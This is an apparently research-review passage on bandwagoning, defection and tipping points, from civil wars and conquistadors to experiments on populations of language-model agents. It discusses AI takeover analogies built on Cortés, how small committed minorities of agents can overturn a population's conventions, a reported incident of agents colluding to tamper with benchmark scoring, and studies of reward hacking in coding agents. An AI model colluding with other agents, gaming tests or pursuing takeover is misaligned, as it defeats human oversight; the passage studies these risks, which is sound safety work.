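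Zachariah Mampilly doubts that fighters simply follow their commanders. When the Tamil Tigers' eastern commander broke with the group in 2004, many eastern Tamils stayed with the Tigers, and the two factions killed each other's members. A commander who changes sides may therefore bring over only part of his force. Still, in *Who Joins and Who Fights?*, Steinwand and Metternich (2020) find considerable support for a trade-off like Christia's, in which groups weigh the benefits of pooling resources against having to share the spoils.

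### Sudan and Myanmar

Sudan's war began between two forces that had seized power together. General Abdel-Fattah Burhan led the army, and General Mohammed Dagalo, known as Hemedti, led the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group with its own gold mines and a base in the western region of Darfur. After their joint coup in October 2021, the two men disagreed over how quickly the RSF should merge into the army. A merger would have deprived Dagalo of the soldiers he needed to enforce any promise about his future. Fighting broke out in April 2023, and the RSF soon overran much of the capital, Khartoum. But the army kept bases there and moved the government to Port Sudan, on the Red Sea.

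Within days, Burhan offered an amnesty and possible places in the army to fighters who left the RSF. ABC News' *Tide shifts in Sudan's war as commanders defect from a notorious militia* (2026) reports that the first major defection did not come until October 2024, when the commander Abu Aqla Kaikel changed sides and helped the army retake Khartoum the following year. By November 2026, senior commanders were switching almost every week and bringing hundreds of fighters with them. One recent defector, Siddiq Ander, accused Dagalo of concentrating power among his relatives, the kind of complaint Christia's theory would predict from a weaker partner.

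The defections have coincided with RSF defeats. Edwards (2026), in *Are defections, battlefield losses beginning to unravel Sudan's RSF?*, describes a force that once seemed increasingly formidable but now suffers from internal disputes. According to Global Rift's *Sudan's Army Is Winning Back Kordofan. Peace Is No Closer* (2026), the army began an offensive in July, broke the siege of al-Obeid, and by mid-November was about 60 kilometres from one of the RSF's main bases in West Kordofan.

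Even so, the RSF is far from defeated. It was still gaining ground in the south-east in late November, according to *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* (Hendawi, 2026). UN experts say it is backed by the United Arab Emirates, which denies giving military aid, while Egypt and Saudi Arabia back the army. The war has killed nearly 60,000 people by one count, and aid groups warn the true toll could be much higher. If the defections are a bandwagon, it is growing slowly. The RSF can still retreat to Darfur, and those who stay can still hope for pay and supplies.

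In Myanmar, the army stayed largely united. It seized power on 1 February 2021 and detained the elected leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, within hours. After soldiers shot protesters, some of the coup's opponents went to border regions where ethnic armies had held territory for decades. Several of those armies trained and armed the new resistance, and the resulting war lasted for years.

In October 2023 three ethnic armies began an offensive in northern Myanmar, and in August 2024 rebels captured Lashio, the headquarters of a regional command. A BBC study that year estimated that the army fully controlled only 21% of the country, although it still held the main cities. These defeats did not cause a general rush to join the rebels. Many officers probably feared punishment, and no single resistance leader could promise them safety on behalf of every group. China also pressed the northern rebel groups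 to stop fighting, and one of them returned Lashio to the army in April 2025. The army regained other towns and held elections between December 2025 and January 2026. Its allied party won, but ethnic armies still held large areas.

### Kabul in 2021 and Damascus in 2024

The Taliban won the twenty-year war in Afghanistan in August 2021, capturing their first provincial capital on the 6th and entering Kabul on the 15th, as President Ashraf Ghani fled. The government officially had about 300,000 soldiers and police, several times as many as the Taliban, though some existed only on the payroll.

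Local deals had prepared the way. After the United States agreed in February 2020 to withdraw its troops, Taliban commanders began approaching soldiers and officials in rural districts, often through village elders. They offered money, amnesty or safe passage home in exchange for weapons and outposts. The deals later spread to provincial capitals. After President Joe Biden confirmed in April 2021 that all American troops would leave, soldiers who held out faced fighting with little air support to defend a government that might soon fall. With each surrender, the remaining garrisons had more reason to expect that nobody else would fight.

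The Soviet-backed Afghan government had lasted much longer without foreign troops. Soviet troops left in February 1989, but Soviet money, fuel and weapons kept arriving, and the government used them to pay and supply militias such as Dostum's. The aid stopped when the Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991. Dostum changed sides early in 1992, and the government fell that April. Its followers seem to have cared more about whether the government could keep paying and supplying them than about whether foreign troops were present.

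Syria's front lines had barely moved since 2020. On 27 November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham launched an offensive from the north-west. They took Aleppo within days and entered Damascus on 8 December, and President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia. Russian aircraft and Iranian-backed fighters had rescued his government earlier in the war. But by 2024 Russian forces were tied down in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Assad. The rebels promised to protect minorities, offered safety to soldiers who surrendered, and negotiated their way into some towns. Many poorly paid conscripts took off their uniforms and went home.

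| | Safe home territory | Foreign support | Offers to those who changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sudan** | Both sides had it | Continued for both sides | Amnesty and places in the army |
| **Myanmar** | Both sides had it | China helped the army to recover | No offer that bound every rebel group |
| **Afghanistan, 2021** | The government had little outside the cities | The government's main backer left | Money, amnesty and safe passage |
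| **Syria, 2024** | Assad had a possible refuge on the coast but did not use it | The government's backers did not save it | Promises of safety and some local deals |

Four cases are too few to separate these causes, especially as researchers and journalists noticed the two collapses because they were so sudden. But the cases rule out some simple explanations. Sudan's army offered generous terms from the beginning, but no major commander accepted them for 18 months. Assad's government had many supporters in a coastal region, yet nobody organised a last stand there. Surrender deals seem to work fastest when soldiers also believe that foreign help has ended and that their colleagues will not fight.

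The two collapses also had different results. The Taliban drove the last organised resistance out of the Panjshir valley in September 2021 and went on to govern all of Afghanistan. Assad fell suddenly, but his successors, who held the capital, took another year to gain most of Syria. Kurdish-led forces kept the north-east until January 2026, when Arab fighters in their ranks went over to the government during an offensive and Kurdish leaders agreed to merge their remaining forces into the national army. Druze militias kept government troops out of much of the southern province of Sweida after heavy fighting in July 2025.

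### Do states join the stronger side?

Weaker states face much the same problem as Christia's commanders, because no higher authority can make a victorious ally keep its promises. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz contrasted states with politicians competing to lead a party. Once one candidate looks likely to win, the others' supporters can safely switch to that candidate, since losing does not endanger them and the winner may reward them. A state that helps the strongest power win may lose its independence, so Waltz expected states with a free choice to join the weaker side. Coups fall between these two cases, since losing can be fatal but officers on the winning side usually keep their careers.

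Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats and not simply against power. A strong neighbour with offensive weapons and hostile intentions provokes more resistance than an equally strong country far away. His evidence came mainly from Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979. He expected states to bandwagon when they are weak, have no available allies, or are choosing late in a war whose result is nearly certain. Garrisons in Afghanistan in August 2021 met all three conditions.

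Schweller calls states that bandwagon for gain "jackals". Italy, for example, entered the Second World War on Germany's side in June 1940, when France was close to defeat. Walt and Schweller agree that a nearly certain victory attracts followers. They disagree mostly about what happens earlier, when an ambitious state still needs help and its neighbours could still stop it.

Jack Levy and William Thompson tested the theory by counting alliances among the great powers over five centuries. In a 2005 study of Europe, they found that great powers tended to form coalitions against the leading land power only once it held about a third or more of the system's military capabilities. At sea, their 2010 study found, states allied with the leading naval power more often than against it, and greater concentrations of naval power led to fewer and smaller opposing coalitions. Levy and Thompson explain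 that sea powers usually want access to markets, not their rivals' territory. A power can therefore grow very strong without provoking a coalition if others do not think it wants to conquer them. However, alliance counts miss some balancing, since a state can also balance by building up its own forces.

Europe may also be unusual in how often its states balanced against a rising power. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth and colleagues drew on eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years of international politics and found no general tendency towards balance. Assyria, Rome and the Chinese state of Qin all came to dominate their regions. Potential opponents often waited for others to resist, or could not tell early enough who the main threat was. Conquerors who could govern and tax the territory they took also grew stronger with each victory.

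Qin grew for more than a century and then conquered the six remaining major states in less than a decade, from 230 to 221 BCE. Its rivals formed several coalitions against it, but Qin broke them up through bribery and separate deals, so balancing only delayed the conquest. Most of the rivals did not bandwagon with Qin in any lasting way, but they failed to act together. One state can therefore gain total control even if few others willingly join it.

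### Cortés and his allies

The Spanish explorer Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, or 600 according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had perhaps 200,000 inhabitants and dominated an empire of several million. It fell in August 1521. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI risk researcher, argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that this conquest and two others make it more plausible that an AI starting with few resources could take over the world. Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, has also used the analogy.

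Kokotajlo's other examples are Francisco Pizarro, who entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo argues that all three had better technology than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better. They could still lose battles, knew little about the places they invaded, and fought other Europeans along the way. He suggests that their other advantage was skill in diplomacy and strategy, perhaps because they had more experience of such encounters. By analogy, an AI might gradually become the real ruler by advising one human faction against another, even without miraculous weapons or the ability to persuade anyone of anything. Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

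In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from later that year, Kokotajlo calls military takeover a "diplomatic process". A conqueror persuades people to obey by defeating rivals one at a time and by becoming the leader people expect everyone to accept. Each victory brings allies for the next battle. Cortés relied heavily on allies in the final siege of Tenochtitlan, where he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Even on the lowest estimate, Spaniards made up little more than 1% of his force.

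But those allies had their own aims. The most important were the Tlaxcalans, whose independent state had long been at war with the Aztecs. They fought Cortés when he first arrived, then allied with him. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, killing many of them, and the Tlaxcalans took in the survivors. People who wanted only to join the expected winner would have had good reason to abandon Cortés at that point. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk cites the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* for the point that rival native peoples sought allies against one another, especially against the strongest local power.

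The Tlaxcalans were therefore balancing against the Aztecs, at least at first. Cortés looked like a useful partner because his force was so small. Other cities hesitated, stayed loyal to Tenochtitlan, or joined him and later left, so some bandwagoning probably followed as his prospects improved. The case supports Kokotajlo's claim that a small newcomer can win with local allies, but it gives less support to the idea that people will rush to join a newcomer because they expect it to rule them. The Tlaxcalans judged the Spaniards by how many had landed without accounting for how many could follow, which may have been a mistake.

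Disease makes the comparison harder because it also helped the Spanish win. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* attributes the victory at Tenochtitlan as much to smallpox as to military resources and strategy. An epidemic had also killed the Inca emperor and helped cause the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Critics of the analogy add that Europeans conquered little of the African interior before the late nineteenth century, when local diseases killed fewer of them.

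Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached central Mexico only after Cortés had advanced a long way, that it also struck his allies, and that Albuquerque succeeded without an epidemic. The comparison with Albuquerque is weaker than it sounds, because he set out to hold ports rather than whole empires, and he failed to take Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513. Kokotajlo accepts that disease probably helped by spreading chaos, and suggests that it may have allowed the Spaniards to betray their allies after Tenochtitlan fell. If so, smallpox may do more to explain why the conquest lasted than why it succeeded, since allies who had lost much of their population were less able to withdraw their support.

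The three examples are also all successes, and without a count of failures they cannot show how likely a small force is to win. Asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen expeditions had wandered the Americas, found little and starved. Still, it is striking that the two largest empires in the Americas both fell.

None of these conquests gave the newcomers full control quickly. After 1521 the Spaniards ruled much of Mexico through native nobles, kept existing systems of tribute and labour, and gave Tlaxcala favoured status. In Peru, the puppet emperor Manco Inca rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and Spain did not crush the last Inca state until 1572. The last independent Maya kingdom survived until 1697. The Spaniards took Tenochtitlan about two years after Cortés landed, but they needed native cooperation for generations.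 This let native communities bargain over taxes, land and local government.

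## Experiments with people on joining, waiting and tipping

Nobody recorded what the garrisons around Kabul or the cities around Tenochtitlan expected one another to do. In an experiment, researchers can control what each person knows about the others and count who joins. Participants risk much less than soldiers, but their choices can show whether people respond to one another as the models assume.

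### Attack games in the laboratory

In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) turned the global game into a choice between two options on a screen. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes the sessions in detail. In Frankfurt and Barcelona, 345 students played in groups of 15. One option paid a safe 20 or 50 points. The other, the attack, paid *Y* points if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise.

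*Y* was a random number between 10 and 90. A high *Y* represented a weak regime, so fewer attackers could bring it down, and they earned more if they did. In most sessions, an attack needed 10 of the 15 students to succeed when *Y* was 40 and five when it was 60. In 13 sessions, everyone saw *Y* itself. In the other 12, each student saw only a private estimate that could be up to 10 points too high or too low.

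Most students followed a threshold rule, attacking when the number they saw was above some value and staying out when it was below. The table shows the average value of *Y* above which a group's attacks succeeded in those sessions, and the threshold the global game predicts for private information.

| Safe payoff | Prediction | Private estimates | Everyone sees *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
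| 50 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

When everyone sees *Y*, the theory allows several equilibria, so attacks might be hard to predict. Yet a single value of *Y* cleanly separated failed attacks from successful ones in 24 of 26 cases. Public information lowered the threshold by about 2.5 points, which made successful attacks slightly more likely but no less predictable. This is evidence against the claim that precise public news makes it arbitrary whether a regime survives. However, the students made 80 decisions under each safe payoff and saw the results after every ten, so they had time to settle on a shared threshold, while officers in a coup may get only one decision.

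Thresholds rose with the safe payoff, as the theory predicts, but when that payoff was 50 they were far lower than predicted. Groups that saw *Y* attacked successfully once it reached about 53, where success paid only three points more than the safe option. These students trusted one another to attack much more than the theory allows. Attacking at 53 was worth the risk only to someone about 95% sure that enough others would join. The theory assumes that a player at the threshold thinks every number of fellow attackers equally likely, which would have put the chance at 60%.

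Experience also affected how readily groups attacked. When the safe payoff was 20, groups that had started with a safe payoff of 50 attacked at values about five points lower than groups that had started with 20. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that early success in a game that needed fewer attackers gave students more trust in their group. A persistently weak state could explain why coups succeed more often where earlier ones did, but it has no counterpart in the laboratory, where both kinds of group faced the same rules.

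### How many steps ahead people reason

Helland, Iachan and colleagues (2021), in *Information quality and regime change*, tested a case where the global game's many rounds of reasoning lead to the opposite result from shallower reasoning. They used the same payoffs, with a safe option worth 20 points, and put 160 students in groups of ten. Private estimates could be wrong by up to 10 points in half the groups and by up to 20 in the rest.

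In this game, the theory predicts that worse information makes people bolder. People who attack and fail always lose the 20 points they would have got from the safe option, but those who succeed gain more when the regime is weaker, so uncertainty adds more to the possible gain than to the possible loss. The predicted threshold falls from 41.4 with good information to 37.8 with poor information. In the first round, the students' average threshold instead rose from 37.1 to 42.8. With only eight groups at each information level, the evidence that poor information made people more cautious is moderate (*p* = 0.08), though the evidence against the theory's predicted difference is stronger (*p* = 0.03).

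Helland and colleagues explain the result with a model in which most people reason only one or two steps ahead. One-step reasoners assume that everybody else will attack, so they attack almost whenever success would pay more than the safe option. Two-step reasoners expect the others to be one-step reasoners. They attack at values above about 34 when information is good, but wait for about 43 when it is poor, because the others' estimates are then more scattered and two-step reasoners are less sure that enough people will attack together. According to the fitted model, 22% of participants reasoned one step, 56% reasoned two, and 22% played the full equilibrium.

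Those shares depend heavily on the assumption that people dislike risk; without it, the estimated share of equilibrium players rises to 71%. In the fitted model, 94% of choices also come from a noisy rule that only makes people more likely to choose the better-paying option. The students' caution is therefore better established than the explanation for it. Helland and colleagues also describe a two-player experiment by Szkup and Trevino in which poor information had the same unexpected effect. Szkup and Trevino explained it differently, proposing that people who are unsure about the facts also become pessimistic about one another. Under either explanation, confusion should help a government when plotters need active supporters.

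The theory is less successful when players differ. If everyone has the same payoffs, people can find the global game's threshold without deep reasoning, by treating every number of fellow attackers as equally likely and choosing the better option. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, reports that the theory predicts a high proportion of choices in such games. He then tested games in which players differ, where this simple belief and the full theory give different answers, and found that the simple belief predicted individual choices better.

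Members of an army differ widely in rank and prospects, so a game in which players have different payoffs resembles a coup more closely than one in which payoffs are equal. The model that Baker and colleagues fitted to historical coups gives all potential participants the same payoffs. The theory performs best in the laboratory when payoffs are equal, but that assumption may be less realistic.

Rigos (2022) found that a small visual change to a two-player investment game affected how people played. In one version, people gradually invested more often as conditions improved, and their average behaviour matched the theory. In the other, they switched abruptly from not investing to investing, and their behaviour came closer to the equilibrium that pays both players most.

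### How a committed minority changes a convention

The attack games test whether people will move together at a single moment. Change can also spread gradually from a committed minority, whose members stick to their choice whatever the others do. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large such a minority has to be to change a group's convention.

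The researchers recruited 194 people online and formed ten groups of 20 to 30. In each interaction, two group members saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. Both gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they did not, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Players saw only their current partner's answer and then got a new partner at random. Each group soon agreed on a name. Players working for the researchers then started typing a different name and continued until the end.

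In five groups, these committed players made up at most 21% of the group, and an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the final round. In the other five groups, the committed players made up between 25% and 31%, and at least 72% of the others adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, one more committed player made the difference between failure and success.

Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people use whichever name they have met most often in about their last 12 encounters. If a quarter of the group is committed to the new name and everyone else still uses the old one, a person has about a 5% chance of meeting the new name in at least half of 12 encounters. If only a fifth is committed, the chance is 2%. Each person who switches then makes the new name more common for everyone else. In large simulated populations, this process sustains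 itself once the committed minority passes about 24%. The threshold rises with memory, from a little over 10% if people remember four encounters to about 40% if they remember a hundred. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value.

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) puts most estimates of the tipping threshold between 20% and 30%. It also describes controlled experiments from 2021 in which James Andreoni and colleagues could use measurable features of a group's members to predict where the group would tip. Such predictions are more useful than a universal percentage, because a 25% minority might easily succeed in one group and fail in another.

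Unlike a regime, the winning side in Centola's naming game could not punish people who switched late, and they lost only a few 10-cent payments. Ordinary players also had no stake in which name won, as long as they matched their partners. Shymanski and colleagues distinguish conventions, which can last because people benefit from coordinating, from norms that people enforce with sanctions. In Centola's simulations, a committed minority could still win when everyone else valued the old convention twice as much as the new one, although the simulated players did not risk prison for choosing the wrong side.

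The experiment also did not test for hysteresis, in which a group stays in its new state after the pressure that moved it there ends. The committed players never left, so nobody knows how many people would have returned to the old name without them.

### Hong Kong's march of July 2016

In Hong Kong, learning that more people planned to protest than they had thought made students less likely to go. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied the march of 1 July 2016, an annual pro-democracy march on the anniversary of the city's return to China. A week before the march, they asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to go and what share of the others in the survey they thought planned to. The true figure was 17%. The day before the march, the researchers gave this figure to a random two-thirds of the students.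 Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone.

In total, 1,234 students completed all three surveys. Compared with similar students who did not receive the figure, those who received it after guessing too low raised their forecast of their fellow students' actual turnout by about 4.5 percentage points, and those who had guessed too high lowered theirs by about 9.5 points. The table converts the published attendance rates into numbers of marchers.

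| Earlier guess about others' plans | Marched after receiving the figure | Marched without receiving it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 8 of 585 (1.4%) | 10 of 288 (3.5%) |
| Above 17% | 18 of 248 (7.3%) | 1 of 113 (0.9%) |

The more people students expected to march, the less they marched themselves. Their decisions were therefore strategic substitutes, which makes this the strongest field evidence against the idea that a growing movement automatically draws in more people.

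Cantoni and colleagues suggest several reasons. One is free-riding, since supporters benefit from a large turnout even if they stay at home. The students also thought a larger protest was more likely both to succeed and to provoke a violent crackdown. Finally, joining a small march is a stronger sign of commitment. Consistent with this, students who marched after learning that fewer people planned to go had friends with more extreme political views than other marchers did.

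Only 37 participants marched, and the largest effect depends on a comparison group of 113 students, only one of whom marched. If four of them had marched, the estimated increase would have been 3.7 percentage points instead of 6.4. Cantoni and colleagues reassigned the students to imaginary treatment groups 10,000 times and found that chance would rarely produce differences as large as the real ones. The evidence is stronger for students who had guessed too high than for those who had guessed too low, whose fall in attendance is significant only at the 10% level. Attendance is self-reported, but almost half the students told the researchers directly that they supported independence for Hong Kong, which was riskier to admit than marching.

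It is also unclear whose turnout mattered to the students. The news was about other participants at their own university. It changed attendance most among students who had guessed too high, but it had no clear effect on how many people they expected to march in the whole city. They may have cared more about how their absence or presence would look to people they knew than about whether the march would succeed.

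Other field studies found that social influence increases protest. Cantoni and colleagues cite research linking higher turnout to the spread of a social network in Russia, classmates' participation in Chile, and mobile phones in Africa. They argue that such studies cannot separate the effect of expecting a large crowd from the effects of learning when to meet or why the cause matters. But they think decisions to protest are most likely to be substitutes in long-running movements under governments that tolerate some protest, while complements may dominate in a single confrontation that will either remove a dictator or crush the opposition. Hong Kong saw much larger protests in 2019, so the students' behaviour in a small annual march did not rule out mass mobilisation later.

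A later experiment in Hong Kong suggests that friends matter. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020) used indirect incentives to get randomly chosen students to attend one protest, and varied how many students in each subject and year group received them. Students who attended because of the incentives were more likely to attend another protest a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed. This effect was larger when more of their classmates had received the incentive. People may therefore stay at home when they hear that many others are going, but still go if their friends ask them to.

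### Stakes, group size and time

Participants in the laboratory games usually earned the equivalent of about €14 to €22 for up to two hours, so the results are weak evidence about decisions in which a wrong choice could mean death. Larger stakes might make people more cautious. In Helland and colleagues' game, the assumed risk aversion raises the equilibrium threshold from 41 to 52 with good information, so people attack only weaker regimes. But their game and the one from Frankfurt and Barcelona both paid people who stayed out the same amount whether the attack succeeded or failed. Neither game therefore included anything like a purge, which could push people to join instead. The Hong Kong students also faced no punishment from the protesters for staying at home.

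The groups of 10 to 30 people in these experiments are close in size to the few dozen commanders who can decide a coup. Even among small groups, size matters. Heinemann and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which pairs readily coordinated on the outcome that was best for everyone, while groups of 14 to 16 did so only after coordinating successfully in other versions of the game. Brocas and Carrillo (2025), in *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, found that even groups with shared goals agreed less often on the correct action in larger networks with fewer local connections, where small pockets of people held on to false beliefs. An army spread across distant provinces has the same weakness, and its officers may not even share goals.

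Timing is the hardest feature of these experiments to compare with a coup. In the attack games, everyone chose at once and saw the result afterwards. In the naming game, a change could spread over many rounds, but players met one partner at a time and never saw how many others had changed. The Hong Kong students learned what others planned to do, but not what they had done. None of these experiments let people see which side was ahead and then desert the other side, as officers in Berlin did in July 1944.

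## Experiments with populations of AI agents

If a few AI systems made a bid for power, the outcome would depend partly on whether the many others at work joined in, ignored it or reported it. Large groups of agents have already misbehaved together. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents organised projects to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark they were working on, which led to a successful cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

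Researchers have used groups of language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to study how many agents it takes to get the rest to join. A single incident can't show this, but in experiments researchers can choose how many agents start on each side and rerun the same group many times.

### How many agents it takes to change a convention

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) paired AI agents at random to play a naming game much like the one in which Centola and colleagues found a tipping point of about 25% among people. Both agents gained 100 points if they chose the same name and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt listed its last few games but did not mention a larger group. The researchers used three versions of Meta's Llama and one of Anthropic's Claude, and each group contained copies of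 only one model.

The groups settled on a shared name without being told to. In a further experiment, every agent began with a history of agreement on one of two names, and the researchers then made some agents always use the other name. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to overturn the convention. The stronger name is the one that groups of agents running that model chose more often when they started with no history.

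| Model | Group size | To overturn the weaker name | To overturn the stronger name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

One agent could change the convention in a group of 48, while in another case a majority of 15 out of 24 was not enough. Groups of Llama 3.1 dropped the weaker name without any committed agents. AI agents therefore have no universal tipping point, and what a minority promotes can matter as much as its size. The figures are rough because each comes from only three to ten runs. The researchers also allowed most of the models only 30 rounds, and a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

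A name could have an advantage in a group even when agents did not favor it at first. In their first game, copies of Llama 3.1 chose the letters Q and M almost equally often. If that game ended in a mismatch, they nearly always switched to the other letter. But an agent that had failed with M and then with Q chose M next in 85% of cases, while an agent that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q in only 45%. This difference helped M spread, and the more agents used M, the more often it succeeded. All 40 groups settled on M.

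An early lead matters most in small groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, and used these probabilities to simulate much larger populations. A word that got ahead by luck often spread to everyone in small populations, but in large ones luck averaged out and the model's preference decided the result. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, the favoured word won 63% of runs in the smallest population shown and 100% in the largest. The size at which the winner became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A divided outcome is also possible, since large populations of Llama never agreed on a word for two of the 11 pairs.

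All these agents could meet any other member of their group, but real agents often communicate with only a few others. Passaro and colleagues placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks and measured how many committed agents it took to overturn a convention at least half the time. On the network with the most unequal connections, the median was 3% of the population if the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% if they held random ones, and 35% if they held the least-connected ones. As in an army, the outcome can depend on which positions supporters hold as well as how many there are. For most models, populations on networks were easier to tip than those in which any agent could meet any other.

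### When a group has two stable states

Agents in the naming game earn points for agreeing. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow a majority without any such reward. The study used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on topics ranging from immigration policy to cats and dogs. Each group contained 50 copies of one model. At each step, a randomly chosen agent received a list of the other 49 agents' opinions and had to say which side it supported. It had no memory of earlier steps, so it didn't know its own previous opinion.

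Let *m* be the balance of opinion in the group. It is 1 if everybody supports opinion A, −1 if everybody supports B, and 0 if the group is evenly divided. For almost all the models and opinions, the probability that an agent chose A closely followed

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures conformity, or how strongly an agent responds to the majority. If β is zero, the agent chooses at random. *h* measures bias, and is positive if the model leans towards A and negative if towards B. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which atoms tend to line up with one another while an outside field pulls them in one direction.

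Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1, so the agents lean slightly towards A. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 60% of the time. If only a quarter of the group supports A, the probability falls to 17%. The group's opinion stops changing, on average, when the share of agents choosing A equals the share who already support it, which means *m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]. Here, that happens when support for A is about 3%, 40% or 99%. The lowest and highest levels are stable, and 40% is the tipping point between them. A group that starts with 45% support for A will usually move to near-unanimity for A, but one that starts with 35% will usually move to near-unanimity for B, even though every agent leans towards A.

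A group has two stable states only if β is greater than 1 and the bias is small enough. The exact condition on the bias, where artanh is the inverse of tanh, is

|*h*| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

This limit is about 0.27 when β is 2 and 0.43 when β is 3, so a group that conforms more strongly can hold a position against a stronger bias among its members. If the bias exceeds the limit, the group ends up on the side its members favour, wherever it starts.

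De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60% of the opinion pairs met both conditions for Google's Gemma 3 27B. The share was about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the theory, they started groups with 95% of agents on the side the model did not favour. The formula correctly distinguished most of the groups that stayed there from those that returned to the favoured side.

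Evenly divided groups of Gemma agents settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When only 10% of the agents started out favoring self-identification, virtually all runs ended with biological sex classification. But when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the groups always returned to renewable energy.

The percentages depend partly on the prompt's wording. The curve kept its shape across five introductions to the prompt, but β and *h* changed enough that some pairs could have two stable states under one introduction and only one under another. Most of the models answered with extended reasoning off or at a minimum, so the results may not apply to agents that deliberate before choosing a side.

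### Lasting changes and larger groups

A group with two stable states can show hysteresis, meaning that it stays changed after the pressure ends. In the example with β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, the equations imply that 15 agents who always support B would tip a group of 50 that had settled on A. If those 15 then left, the group would stay with B. Six agents who always support A would then bring it back.

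De Marzo and colleagues added 35 committed agents to a group of 50 Gemma agents and later removed them. The group kept the opinion the committed agents had promoted. When the choice concerned renewable energy, even 225 committed agents could not produce a lasting change. The researchers also raised and lowered the number of committed agents step by step, and found that a group could hold either opinion with the same number present, depending on which side had been stronger before.

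The minority of 35 against 50 made up 41% of the combined group, so this demonstration provides little evidence of what a small conspiracy could do. De Marzo and colleagues report that for some opinions a minority of less than 10% would be enough. They also note that agents respond to the opinions they are shown, not to the group's true composition. A minority that posts more messages than everyone else could therefore pass for a majority, much as coup plotters do when they make a broadcast.

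Hysteresis does not always occur, however. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) found that average behaviour returned towards its earlier level once the pressure ended. Whether a captured population recovers by itself may therefore depend on the model and the decision.

Large populations might be harder to capture if conformity weakened as groups grew. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) found in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* that conformity did weaken with group size for most models. They estimated that agreement became practically unattainable above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

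In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) argues that these limits reflect how models read long lists. GPT-4o followed a clear majority at every group size but had trouble detecting a narrow one among hundreds of entries. When Itkin added the totals for each side to the prompt, GPT-4o's conformity no longer fell as the group grew. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, counted accurately without the totals and showed no size limit. The 2026 experiments by De Marzo and colleagues also found no general weakening of conformity between 20 and 500 agents. If anything, it rose slightly and bias fell. A group's size alone therefore offers little protection against bandwagoning, especially if agents can see a running total.

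### How cheating spreads among coding agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that could cheat on programming tasks, a harder step than stating an opinion. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and predictions of each fixed in advance. They used six leading models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played.

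Each problem came with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. An agent could submit correct code and fail the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to produce the answer the test required. The instructions explicitly prohibited cheating. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

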